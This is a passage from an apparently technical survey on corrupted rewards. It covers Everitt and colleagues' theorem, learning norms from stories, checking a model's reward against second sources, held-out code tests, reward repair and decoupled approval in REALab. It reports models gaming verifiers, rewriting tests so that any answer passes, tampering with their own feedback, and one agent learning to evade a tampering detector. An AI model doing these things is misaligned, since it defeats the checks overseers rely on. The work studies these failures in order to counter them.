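Everitt and colleagues prove it by building a simpler policy for comparison. This policy wanders until it has learned the rewards and then switches to UCRL2, a standard algorithm for learning an ordinary MDP. If $N$ is the bound on learning time, its regret after $t$ steps is at most

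$$N + c\,D\,|\mathcal S|\sqrt{t\,|\mathcal A| \log t} + \sqrt t.$$

The first term bounds the regret from the wandering, since each step adds at most 1. The second is the regret of UCRL2 when it succeeds. The third accounts for a failure, which has probability at most $1/\sqrt t$ and adds at most $t$ to the regret. All three terms become negligible relative to $t$ as $t$ grows.

The Bayesian agent must do at least as well on average as the simpler policy, because it chooses the policy with the lowest expected regret given its beliefs. Its regret therefore can't grow in proportion to $t$ in any environment it considers possible, because its expected regret would then eventually exceed that of the simpler policy.

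This is the same agent that could lose almost all its reward when every state was self-observing. It reasons in the same way, but from different data. The theorem does not cover an agent that maximises observed reward.

The guarantee is also about the very long run. The constant $c$ is about 42, so in the 5-state example the bound on average regret is still about 0.09 per step after a billion steps.

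### Which sources of feedback meet the condition

Everitt and colleagues apply the theorem to four ways of learning a reward. One is *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the agent watches a person who knows the true reward and infers it from the person's choices. The others include learning from stories and receiving an occasional careful human evaluation, which is one version of *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*.

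| Source | Where the agent can learn about a state | Verdict of Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | only in that state | works only if nothing is corrupt |
| Watching a person's choices | in states a few steps away | often too few observers |
| Stories | wherever it can hear a story | enough observers, under fairly realistic assumptions |
| Occasional careful evaluation | in a safe place such as the laboratory | meets the safe-state condition, under fairly realistic assumptions |

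Ordinary reinforcement learning fails because each state has one observer, and 1 is greater than $2q$ only if $q$ is zero.

Watching a person is better, because a choice is evidence about the places it leads to. If the person goes to the kitchen when the shower was equally close, the kitchen is probably worth at least as much. But a choice is evidence only about places the person could reach from where they made it. In a long corridor where each choice tells the agent about the rooms on either side, evidence about any room comes from at most two others, so one corrupt room is enough to break the condition, however long the corridor is. Everitt and colleagues also construct a case in which all the evidence comes from the corrupt state and misleads the agent completely.

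### Learning from stories

Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) illustrates the idea with a robot that has to collect a prescription as quickly as possible. The fastest way is to rob the pharmacy. People in stories usually wait in line and pay, so a robot rewarded for behaving like them would do the same.

In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) describe Quixote, their system for turning stories into a reward function. They pay people online to write short accounts of a task. The system groups sentences with similar meanings into events, discards any sentence that fits no group, and works out the orders in which events can occur. It then matches events to the agent's available actions by comparing the meanings of the words, and drops events that match no action. The remaining plots form a tree, and the agent earns a reward for each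 action that moves it along a branch. The agent's position in the tree is part of its state, which stops it from earning the same reward repeatedly by walking in and out of a building, as the boat did by circling the lagoon.

Harrison and Riedl's test case was a simulated bank robbery with 97 possible actions. Without stories, and with a reward for getting the robber out of the bank with the money, the agent had him walk in, open the till, take the money and leave. He never dealt with the teller or the police, a sequence no story described. With a reward for reaching any ending, the police arrived at once and arrested him before he had taken anything. The stories were meant to fill in the behaviour that these rewards left out, but how much they could contribute depended on the matching step. Raising the similarity required for a match from 0.6 to 0.8 reduced the number of usable plots from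 2,936 to 3.

The example also shows a limit of stories as evidence about the true reward. A reward built from these stories favours robbing a bank the way people describe it. Stories contain both good and bad conduct, so the agent needs a way to tell them apart.

In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) trained language models to classify descriptions of behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, using the American children's comic strip *Goofus & Gallant*. The strip's examples come already labelled, because Gallant always behaves well and Goofus never does. The best version was right up to 90 percent of the time on the comic strip, and 83 and 85 percent of the time on two other collections of text.

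*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) then used this classifier alongside a task reward in three text-based games. In one, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and it is quicker to beat up an informant and shoot the robber than to talk to them. An agent with only the task reward learned the violent route, while two agents whose task reward was multiplied by the classifier's output almost always took the peaceful one.

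Good conduct required giving up more reward in a game about a post office clerk, where helping a customer meant losing the reward for stamping a form. Those two agents rarely helped anyone. A third agent, which used the classifier to adjust its choice of action at every step, helped much more often but earned only about 40 percent of the highest task score.

The classifier's errors were sometimes strange. Al Nahian and colleagues had people write several descriptions of each action and averaged the classifier's confidence over them. The averages leaned towards "acceptable" for shooting the robbers and making fun of others, and towards "unacceptable" for walking north, south, east or west. Its labels also depended on the wording. With one of three sets of descriptions for the superhero game, the classifier mislabelled some actions, and the agent mixed violent and peaceful behaviour.

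These errors weaken the case for stories. The theorem depends on the number of places where the agent receives reports, and an agent with this classifier could consult it anywhere. But the classifier gives the same description the same label everywhere, so if it labels shooting robbers as acceptable, an agent that consults it in a hundred rooms receives the same mistake a hundred times. Stories protect the agent from a sensor that fails in the shower, but not from errors in the stories themselves or in the program that interprets them.

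Stories can also influence a system directly. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that training the company's language model on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably improved its conduct in tests that looked nothing like the stories. The theorem does not apply to this method, because the model does not use the stories to estimate a reward that it then pursues.

### Occasional careful evaluation

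If the agent can return to a safe state, such as the laboratory, where it gets a correct evaluation of every state, it does not matter how many other states are corrupt. The agent also does not need to know $q$. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gives a language model this kind of check with a single verified record.

This approach works only if the laboratory is safe. An agent that relies on a majority can still get the right answer when a few observers are corrupt, but one that trusts only the laboratory has no such protection. Safety also requires more than a dry sensor, because the evaluator judges the shower from a description. The description must be accurate, and the evaluator must understand what the designers want.

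Careful evaluations take up people's time, so it matters which states the agent asks about. Mancuso and colleagues propose asking the question that most reduces the limit on the agent's possible regret, but they did not test this. They assume that similar states have similar rewards, so clean states near a corrupt one give a lower and an upper limit on its true reward. In their grid, the corner cell that showed 11 must be worth between 6 and 7, so the agent would learn little by asking about it. A corrupt state far from any clean one has wider limits, and asking about it could change the agent's plans.

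### Where the assumptions can fail

The theorem assumes that whether a report is wrong depends on where the agent receives it. This assumption fits a sensor that fails when the agent is in the shower. Everitt and colleagues accept that other errors, such as a person acting irrationally or an evaluator misjudging a situation, probably need different assumptions.

*REALab* (2020) uses a more general model in which corruption can also depend on the question and on the state of the person answering, including their mood and what they know. Suppose the robot's owner is too embarrassed to discuss the shower and always says it is fine, whichever room the robot is in. The reports the robot hears about the hall and the kitchen are all correct, but every room is corrupt by the theorem's definition because the robot hears a false report about the shower in each one.

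Other assumptions about corruption can make the agent's task easier. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), which applies decoupling to actions the agent does not take, considers corruption that adds a fixed amount to every answer received in a given state. If the shower added 0.1 to every report, the robot could still learn from the reports it received there that the kitchen is 0.8 better than the hall. A majority vote would discard that information. In the original example, the short circuit leaves no such information to recover.

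The designers also have to supply $q$, an upper limit on the number of corrupt states. An overestimate is safe as long as there are enough observers, but without safe states, $q$ must be less than half the number of states, so most states have to be clean. If $q$ is too low, the robot can learn a false reward. For example, if it assumed at most one corrupt room but received a false value of 1 for the shower in both the hall and the kitchen, it would believe that value. It would notice its mistake only if one corrupt room could not explain the values it received, for example if they were different in all three rooms.

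The agent also has to know where it is. A robot that wrongly believes it is in the laboratory will trust whatever it hears. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* allows for random false information about the next state as well as the reward. Repeated visits can correct these random errors, but they can't correct a location sensor that always shows "laboratory" when the robot is in the shower.

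A similar distinction applies to corruption that changes over time. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) deals with corruption that occurs at random times, which repeated visits can also overcome if it is rare enough. Corruption that the agent itself can spread is harder to overcome. If the robot can disable the sensor for the whole house, the number of corrupt rooms rises from one to three, and the reports that used to outnumber the shower's corrupt report now agree with it.

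Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when there are infinitely many states. An agent cannot visit them all, so it has to generalise from the states it has seen, and a majority vote among those does not determine the rewards of states it has not visited.

The assumption that there are no traps matters because the agent learns by visiting every state. A robot that tries every room in a real house may fall down the stairs and be unable to get up. If the laboratory evaluated every state for the robot, the robot could learn that the bottom of the stairs is bad without going there. It would still have to learn which actions lead to the stairs, preferably without trying them.

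### Errors that all observers share

A majority vote fails if every observer makes the same mistake, for the same reason that the robot could not rule out the mirrored house. Suppose each report about a state $s'$ equals $g(\dot R(s'))$, where the distortion $g$ is the same everywhere. The agent would see the same reports if $g(\dot R(s'))$ were the true reward and every report were correct, so no way of counting the reports can distinguish the two cases.

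Shared errors are easy to mistake for independent ones because each observer, viewed alone, looks equally reliable in both cases. Suppose five observers each answer yes-or-no questions and are wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 6 percent of questions, and adding observers brings this close to zero. But if they are all wrong about the same questions, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time, and adding observers who share those errors doesn't help.

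*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for language models that treat their own most common answer as correct. If a hidden common cause influences all the answers, then as their number grows, the vote settles on whichever answer that cause makes most common. Except in special cases, the reward estimate remains biased even with unlimited answers.

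More observers therefore help only if their errors have different causes. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of feedback, and compare this to how people learn values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements. Water in the robot's sensor cannot change the values in a comic strip, and odd labels from a classifier need not affect a supervisor in the laboratory. But a supervisor who grew up reading the same comic strip may well share its mistakes, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it appears.

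## Checking a language model's reward against a second source

The learnability theorem covers an agent that draws the right conclusions from the reports it receives, but a language model given the same reports may fail to do so. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, by Arman Nik Khah, tests this with a game in which one line of evidence settles whether the reward channel is corrupt.

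### One verified record

In the game, one of two options pays 1 point per round and the other pays nothing. A reporter announces what each choice paid, and the language model reads the rules and a log of past rounds. The reports are accurate through round 4. After that, the payouts may swap, the reporter may start reporting the opposite of every result for the rest of the game, or both or neither may happen.

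Suppose option M gave a reward in the first four rounds. The log then shows 0 points for M in round 5 and 1 point for the other option, W, in round 6. Either the rewards swapped and the reporter is honest, or the rewards stayed the same and the reporter is lying. Both explanations produce the same log, just as the original and mirrored houses produced the same readings. Nik Khah therefore adds a *verified record*, which shows one round's actual result next to the reported one. The reporter is honest if M really gave 0 points in round 5, and lying if it gave 1.

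Nik Khah generated 64 versions of the game, called worlds, and wrote each one in four styles: a terse log, meeting minutes, a narrated story and a sports commentary. Three open models classified the reporter as honest or not, answering with a single letter and no written reasoning. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The table shows how often each model was right.

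| What happened after round 4 | Do the reports flip? | Does the record match the report? | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | yes | 84% | 62% | 74% |
| Payouts swapped | yes | yes | 76% | 42% | 52% |
| Reporter began lying | yes | no | 93% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Both | no | no | 94% | 100% | 99.6% |

The models nearly always identified a lying reporter but often failed to recognize an honest one. Qwen 72B labeled an honest reporter a liar 38 percent of the time when nothing had changed and 58 percent when the payouts had swapped.

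These errors could mean that the model misunderstood the prompt, so Nik Khah also tested prompts that stated the answer. With nothing else changed, Qwen 72B got every answer right, so its 38 percent error rate comes from faulty inference. A fourth model, Llama 8B, was right only 62 percent of the time even when the prompt stated the answer, and Nik Khah discarded its other results.

Another control removed the record, so nothing distinguished the two stories. Qwen 72B then answered "lying" every time the reports had flipped and 19 percent of the time when they had not. A model that answered "lying" whenever the reports had flipped, and only then, would score 50 percent on the prompts with a record. Qwen 72B scored 76 percent on those prompts, and its answers matched that rule only 55 percent of the time, so it was using the record.

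Details that carry no information about the reporter also affected the verdict. When nothing had changed, Qwen 72B cleared the honest reporter 84 percent of the time if the record was about round 5, but 40 percent if it was about round 6. In these worlds, each round had its own letter for "honest", so Nik Khah built a second set with the letters reversed to separate the two effects. The round mattered most for the Qwen models and the letter for Llama. Neither changed any model's accuracy on lying reporters by more than 3.5 percentage points.

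Two additions failed to improve the results, though both should have helped. A reminder that payouts swap about as often as reporters start lying barely changed the results or made them slightly worse. Adding the record to a prompt that already stated the answer cut Llama's accuracy from 96 to 71 percent in cases where nothing had changed, even though the record agreed with the reporter.

Nik Khah had set rules in advance for discounting unreliable results. A model had to be right at least 90 percent of the time when the prompt stated the answer, and it could not score higher with the record alone than with the record and the answer together. The rules did not specify whether these tests applied to a model's overall scores or to each situation separately. If they apply to each situation, which is the stricter reading, they discount both of the largest models' error rates on honest reporters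 when payouts were swapped, as well as Llama's 26 percent when nothing had changed. Qwen 72B's 38 percent when nothing had changed still counts, as do the smaller Qwen model's error rates of 16 and 24 percent.

The experiment comes from a single-author preprint and used open models from 2024, which are far behind current ones. A model that reasons in writing before answering might also clear honest reporters more often.

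### From a verdict to a choice

A correct verdict helps an agent only if the agent acts on it. The log therefore ends with two rounds on two new options, C and D, and in a separate prompt Nik Khah asked the models which one pays. If a lying reporter says that C paid 1 and D paid 0, the right choice is D. The record covers only the old options, so a model has to use the reporter's dishonesty to work out the answer.

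Nik Khah looked at the cases where a model had correctly identified a lying reporter. The Qwen models chose the right new option in only 12 to 20 percent of these cases, and Llama in 37 to 44 percent. They mostly chose the option the lying reporter had recommended. The Qwen models were right about 99 percent of the time when the prompt stated the answer, so they had understood the question.

An agent that did act on such verdicts would reverse correct rewards whenever it wrongly judged an honest reporter to be dishonest. In training, designers can avoid relying on the model's judgement by having a program compare the two sources.

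### Scoring one answer in two presentations

A common second source is another score for the same answer. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that some such source is necessary if an answer's presentation can inflate its score. Suppose a reward model, trained to score answers, gives an answer 8 points. The answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and gain 3 from its presentation. A detector that receives only the observed scores cannot tell whether they are all deserved or all inflated by the same amount, whatever their distribution. Clipping or averaging the scores doesn't help, because the result still depends only on those scores.

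Their main example involves *tokens*, the numbered pieces of text that language models read and write. Different models number their tokens differently. If a training program passes one model's token numbers directly to a reward model with another numbering, the reward model scores a different text from the one a user would read. Tian and colleagues therefore score each answer twice. The observed score $R^{\text{obs}}$ uses the raw numbers. For the canonical score $R^{\text{canon}}$, the program turns the answer into ordinary text and encodes it again with the reward model's own numbering. The difference

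$$D = R^{\text{obs}} - R^{\text{canon}}$$

measures how much of the score depends on the presentation.

Tian and colleagues' method gives each answer a weight between 0 and 1, which falls as $D$ rises above its normal range. It applies the weights before GRPO rescales the rewards within a group, because one inflated score also changes the other answers' rescaled rewards. For example, if one of eight answers has an inflated score and the other seven score 0, ordinary rescaling gives the inflated answer 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. Multiplying the inflated answer's value by 0.1 afterwards reduces it to 0.26, but the other seven keep their full penalty. With the same weight, the method limits the inflated answer's value to 0.1 and the others' penalty to about 0.014.

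The experiment tested the new method on a small Llama model. Under ordinary GRPO with raw token numbers, the observed score rose from −1.9 to 9.6 and the answers grew to the maximum length. With the new method, the canonical score rose from 3.1 to 4.9. Most of this improvement probably came from training on the canonical score itself, since the average weight never fell below 0.98.

A second test kept the original score as the training target. One language model graded medical answers against a list of criteria, and another judged them without the list. An answer kept its full weight if the first score was no more than about 0.16 higher than the second. The weight fell to about half at a difference of 0.2 and to 7 percent at 0.3. A third model, which played no part in training, rated the results at 0.317, compared with 0.271 for ordinary GRPO. The grader still gave credit for 22 percent of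 the criteria where the independent judge did not, down from 25 percent.

Tian and colleagues also prove which attacks this comparison cannot detect. If flattery adds 3 points to both scores, $D$ does not change. The false alarm rate and miss rate of any test based on score differences then add up to at least 1, which is no better than guessing. Shared errors limit a majority vote in the same way. A large difference does not prove an attack either, since two honest judges can disagree.

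Paraphrasing an instruction can also change a model's score. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) finds this in models that score a robot's recorded movements against a written instruction. Averaging the scores over several paraphrases reduces the effect but requires more calls to the model. Training the model to score paraphrases alike also reduces it, without requiring extra calls after training.

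A stronger check is to change the task in a way that should leave a correct answer correct. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models just listed the eastbound trains by name, which passes a check on the original trains. Helff and colleagues then checked the same answer on a copy of the task with every train and car renamed, where the red-car rule still works but the list of names fails.

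GPT-5-mini gave 0, 32 and 84 such false solutions at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model, each with a different check as its reward. The gap between the two scores appeared midway through training and kept growing with the ordinary check, but stayed near zero with the renamed check. This method works only on tasks with a known transformation that preserves correct answers, and most tasks don't have one.

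### Held-out tests for code

For programming tasks, the second source is usually another set of tests. A developer rewards a program for passing some tests and holds back others to check whether it works in general. On the long programming tasks in *SpecBench* (2026), both weak and strong models passed nearly all the visible tests, and they differed only on the held-out ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores, but every model did worse on the held-out tests.

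In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how much a better set of tests improves training. The experiment used 250 short Python problems, each with about three original tests and about 105 additional ones from a later project. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the additional tests, with everything else the same. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

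The copy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the copy trained on the additional tests. On new problems, scored with the larger kind of test set, it did only 0.20 points worse, and Zhang ruled out a deficit of more than 0.75 points with 95 percent confidence. Both copies had improved. If anything, this scoring favours the other copy, which makes the small difference more convincing.

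The weak tests rewarded wrong programs. In about 12 percent of the groups where any program passed the original tests, all the passing programs failed the additional ones, so GRPO pushed the model only towards wrong programs. But the share of such programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same errors. On the problem with the most lasting errors, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different, so there was no single trick to learn, unlike with the errors that Egashira and colleagues planted. Zhang found no growth in two other small model families either, but the result may not hold for larger models or longer training.

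The outcome is much worse when the model can tamper with the tests. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model could rewrite both the file for its answer and the file containing the test. The observed reward was 1 if the test passed. The true reward, used only for evaluation, was 1 only if the expression solved the original problem.

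Of eight models trained directly on the observed reward, two learned to cheat and the rest got better at the task. Khalifa and colleagues then gave the other models about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model before the same reward training. They had kept every example that passed its test, including the 1.2 percent that were cheats. After the reward training, one model with 7 billion parameters cheated on 96 percent of problems, almost always by making the test accept anything. Checking the examples against the true reward would have removed the cheats before training.

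Held-out tests catch most crude cheating. *X-Coder* (2026) reports that 60 of 700 manually inspected programs contained memorised sample answers or guesses, and that 59 of those 60 failed every held-out test. But *EvilGenie* (2025) describes three cases in which a coding agent's shortcut passed both the visible and the held-out tests because the problem's test cases were poorly distributed. Some attempts at cheating also fail the visible tests, so comparing results on the two sets does not detect them.

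In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on a model's internal activity as it writes code. When they trained the detector to recognise every attempt to cheat, including failed ones, and used its output as a penalty, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91 percent to 1–5 percent.

The held-out tests can also be wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests and failed the additional ones, and confirmed that 48 percent were wrong. The others included correct programs that a faulty test rejected and programs that ran out of time. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) finds that 55 percent of the tasks it judged in SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks used for training, have a hidden test that rejects correct solutions. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two other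 benchmarks. When two sets of tests disagree, the developer needs further evidence to tell which is wrong.

### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Feedback from people can supply that further evidence, and designers can use it to correct a reward they already have. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original reward $R_0$ and learn a correction $g$ for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$:

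$$R(s,a,s') = R_0(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

One of their tests is a small garden where the agent should water all the tomatoes. When the agent stands at the sprinkler, every tomato looks watered, and the original reward counts them all as watered. The method trains an agent on the current reward and pairs its runs with those of a *reference policy*, which here waters only some of the tomatoes. A person says which run in each pair is better. The method then updates $g$ to fit these answers, trains the agent again and repeats.

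A comparison leaves open which reward to change. Suppose the original reward gives the sprinkler run 90 and the watering run 60, and the person prefers the watering run. Lowering the first score or raising the second would both fit this answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues choose $g$ by minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{agree}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{disagree}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big].$$

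Here $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two runs in a pair, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run. The first term penalises rewards that fit the person's answers badly. The second discourages changes where the original reward already ranked the pair correctly. The third discourages changes to the better run where the original ranking was wrong, so the method mostly lowers the score of the sprinkler run. Raising the better run's score instead would also have rewarded the reference policy's mistakes. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink over time, so the comparisons can outweigh the last two terms if the original reward was too low somewhere.

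The other three tests were simulations of pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment and motorway traffic, each with a flawed reward. The traffic reward, for example, was the average speed, which self-driving cars could raise by blocking a slip road so nobody else could join. Repairing the reward matched or beat every alternative that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried, including learning a reward from comparisons alone, and it beat the reference policy in all four tests. Its lead over each alternative was statistically significant at some point in every test except traffic, though each result averages only three runs. Without the second and third terms, performance was lower and less stable.

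They also prove that once retraining stops changing the agent's policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. By then, the repaired reward ranks the agent's runs at least as high as the reference runs and agrees with the person's comparisons between them. The proof assumes that these comparisons contain no errors and cover every run that either policy can produce.

In the experiments, a program, not people, generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random error, so the results do not show how well the method would work with a person's systematic mistakes. The repair can also stop working if the agent continues to train. In the insulin simulation, the treatment eventually got worse when the agent trained on the repaired reward for longer than it had during the repair, possibly because the extra training led to behaviour that none of the comparisons covered.

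## Asking about actions the agent does not take

A second source of feedback is less useful if the agent's own action corrupts it. If the house robot splashes water on its sensor and then asks how good splashing was, the answer arrives through the wet sensor. Asking about randomly chosen states would help, but many of those questions would be about states the robot rarely visits. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues let the agent ask about an action other than the one it takes in its current state.

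In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. It carries out the first, asks a supervisor about the second, and learns only from the answer. The answer is an *approval*, a rating that already takes the action's long-term consequences into account. The agent can therefore look for the action with the highest approval now and ignore all later feedback (a discount factor of 0).

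Uesato and colleagues compare decoupled approval with a slower method in which the agent describes each action to a person and waits for a rating before acting. Because the rating comes first, taking the action cannot corrupt it. Decoupled approval aims for similar protection without the wait. It targets *tampering*, in which the agent changes the feedback it receives instead of doing the task better.

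### An apple and a button

Suppose an agent can collect an apple, which has an approval of 1, or press a button, which has an approval of 0. The button also adds 10 to the next answer, whatever the question was. There are four possible answers:

| What the agent does | Answer about the apple | Answer about the button |
|---|---|---|
| Collects the apple | 1 | 0 |
| Presses the button | 11 | 10 |

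An ordinary learner always receives feedback about what it has just done. It gets 1 for the apple and 10 for the button, so it learns to press the button.

With decoupled approval, the agent receives all four answers. If it chooses both actions equally often, the answers about the apple average 6 and the answers about the button average 5. This difference of 1 equals the difference in true approval. It stays the same however often the agent presses the button, because if the agent presses it with probability $p$, the two averages are $1 + 10p$ and $10p$.

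### Why an equal shift cancels

The method works here because the button shifts all answers equally. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval of action $k$ in state $s$. The agent carries out another action $a$, arrives in state $s'$ and receives

$$\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}.$$

The offset $c_{s'}$ can be different in every state, but it cannot depend on the question $k$.

Uesato and colleagues apply the idea to *policy gradients*, a family of algorithms that adjust a policy directly. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ is the direction of change that makes action $k$ more likely. Each step of training works like this:

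1. In state $s$, draw an action $a$ and a question $k$ independently from $\pi_\theta$.
2. Carry out $a$, arrive in $s'$ and receive the answer $\tilde d$ about $k$.
3. Change the parameters by $\alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change.

With $k = a$, this is an ordinary policy gradient trained on approval. Leaving out $\alpha$, the average change is

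$$\mathbb E\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb E[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The last term is a product of two averages because the offset depends on $a$, and the agent drew $k$ independently of $a$. The second of those averages is zero, since the probabilities of all actions add up to 1:

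$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k \mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The offset therefore drops out, and the average change is the same as with uncorrupted answers. In ordinary learning, $k$ and $a$ are the same action, so the product step fails and the offset pushes the policy towards actions that raise it.

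The supervisor does not need to know that the button affects the feedback. It is enough to rate the button lower than the apple.

The offset cancels only on average. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds of choosing the apple, and suppose the agent starts at even odds. An answer about the apple then changes $\theta$ by half its value, and an answer about the button changes it by minus half its value. The four answers in the table give changes of 0.5, 0, 5.5 and −5, which average 0.25. Without the button's bonus, the changes would be 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, with the same average. The bonus makes the standard deviation of the changes about 15 times as large, so the agent needs about 220 times as many answers to estimate the average equally well. It needs fewer extra answers as it learns to leave the button alone.

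### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value after each answer about that action. Drawing the two actions independently is not enough here, because the policy changes during training.

Suppose the agent goes through two phases of 100 steps each. It chooses the button 90 percent of the time in the first phase and 10 percent in the second, both when it acts and when it picks an action to ask about.

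| | Answers about the apple | Answers about the button |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 10 answers, average 10 | 90 answers, average 9 |
| Second phase | 90 answers, average 2 | 10 answers, average 1 |
| All answers together | average 2.8 | average 8.2 |

The apple leads by 1 in each phase, but the button is far ahead overall. Most of the questions about the button come from the phase when the agent was also pressing it, so those answers contain more of the bonus.

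*Importance weighting* corrects this by dividing the size of each update by the probability of asking that question. Rarely asked questions then count for more, and the two phases have equal weight. The averages become 6 for the apple and 5 for the button. Policy gradients need no extra correction because they already include this division, since $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ equals $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ divided by $\pi_\theta$.

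Uesato and colleagues prove that with this correction, the differences between the estimated values converge to the differences in true approval. They also ran each method 100 times in a simulation, using the numbers from the apple and button example and random starting estimates. With the correction, decoupled Q-learning favoured the better action on more than 80 percent of steps in 98 runs. Without the correction, it did so in 15 runs, and ordinary Q-learning on approval never did. The uncorrected version often succeeded when the starting estimates made pressing the button unlikely.

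Another test used 1,000 small, randomly generated environments, each with 10 states, 4 actions, and offsets larger than the rewards. A run counted as a success if the agent earned more than 80 percent of the true reward that its supervisor could earn. Decoupled policy gradients succeeded in all 1,000 environments, while policy gradients succeeded in 35 percent when the agent asked about the action it took.

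### Actions that inflate their own ratings

The cancellation fails if pressing the button adds 10 only to answers about the button. Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandising*. For example, a chatbot might send its supervisor a persuasive message about the value of persuasive messages.

Answers about the apple now always equal 1. Answers about the button average $10p$, because they include the bonus only when the agent has also pressed the button. The button's average is therefore higher than the apple's when the agent presses it more than 10 percent of the time. Training makes presses more common above that threshold and rarer below it. If the bonus were 100, the threshold would be 1 percent.

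Decoupling still helps, since an ordinary learner would compare 10 with 1 no matter how rarely it pressed the button. But the outcome now depends on where training starts. Uesato and colleagues suspect a guarantee is possible if the agent is unlikely enough to choose self-aggrandising actions at every step, but they leave the proof to future work. They also acknowledge that assuming an equal shift is too strong for many real situations. For instance, an assistant that changes its user's preferences may raise some ratings and lower others.

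### The REALab experiment

*REALab* is a simulated three-dimensional world in which the agent can physically interfere with its own feedback. An ordinary simulator sends the reward through a channel that nothing in the simulation can alter. In REALab, the feedback is the distance between two blocks on the floor. The supervisor program sets this distance by moving one block, and the agent reads it. If the agent pushes the block that the program moves, only the next reading is wrong, because the program then repositions it. If the agent pushes the other block, all later readings are wrong.

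Uesato and colleagues used a task in which the agent should collect small apples worth 1 each, stand on a sensor to unlock a door, and then collect a large apple worth 10. The large apple ends the episode, so the agent should leave it until last. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any point. The table gives the share of such episodes and the average true reward per episode:

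| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning from rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
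| Standard learning from rewards it cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came with the switch from rewards to approval. The short-sighted approval agents had no reason to go looking for the blocks. They collected apples until their route passed a block, threw it to raise the next reading, and went back to the apples. Decoupling removed most of this tampering. With policy gradients, it brought the rate down to 6 percent, the same as for the agent that could not alter its rewards. That agent gained nothing from moving the blocks, so it probably moved them by accident.

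Each result averages only two runs with different random seeds. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for standard learning, which varied by 20 points across three runs. True rewards varied by up to 1, so the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 means little. The blocks in REALab do not strictly satisfy the equal-shift assumption, which suggests that the method tolerates some departure from it.

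The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples. Its output served as a penalty, and the episode ended when the estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50 percent. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent it had not encountered before. But an agent trained against it eventually learned to evade it by turning back and forth between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. This agent tampered without triggering the detector in 46 percent of episodes. A detector works better alongside a method that gives the agent no reason to evade it.

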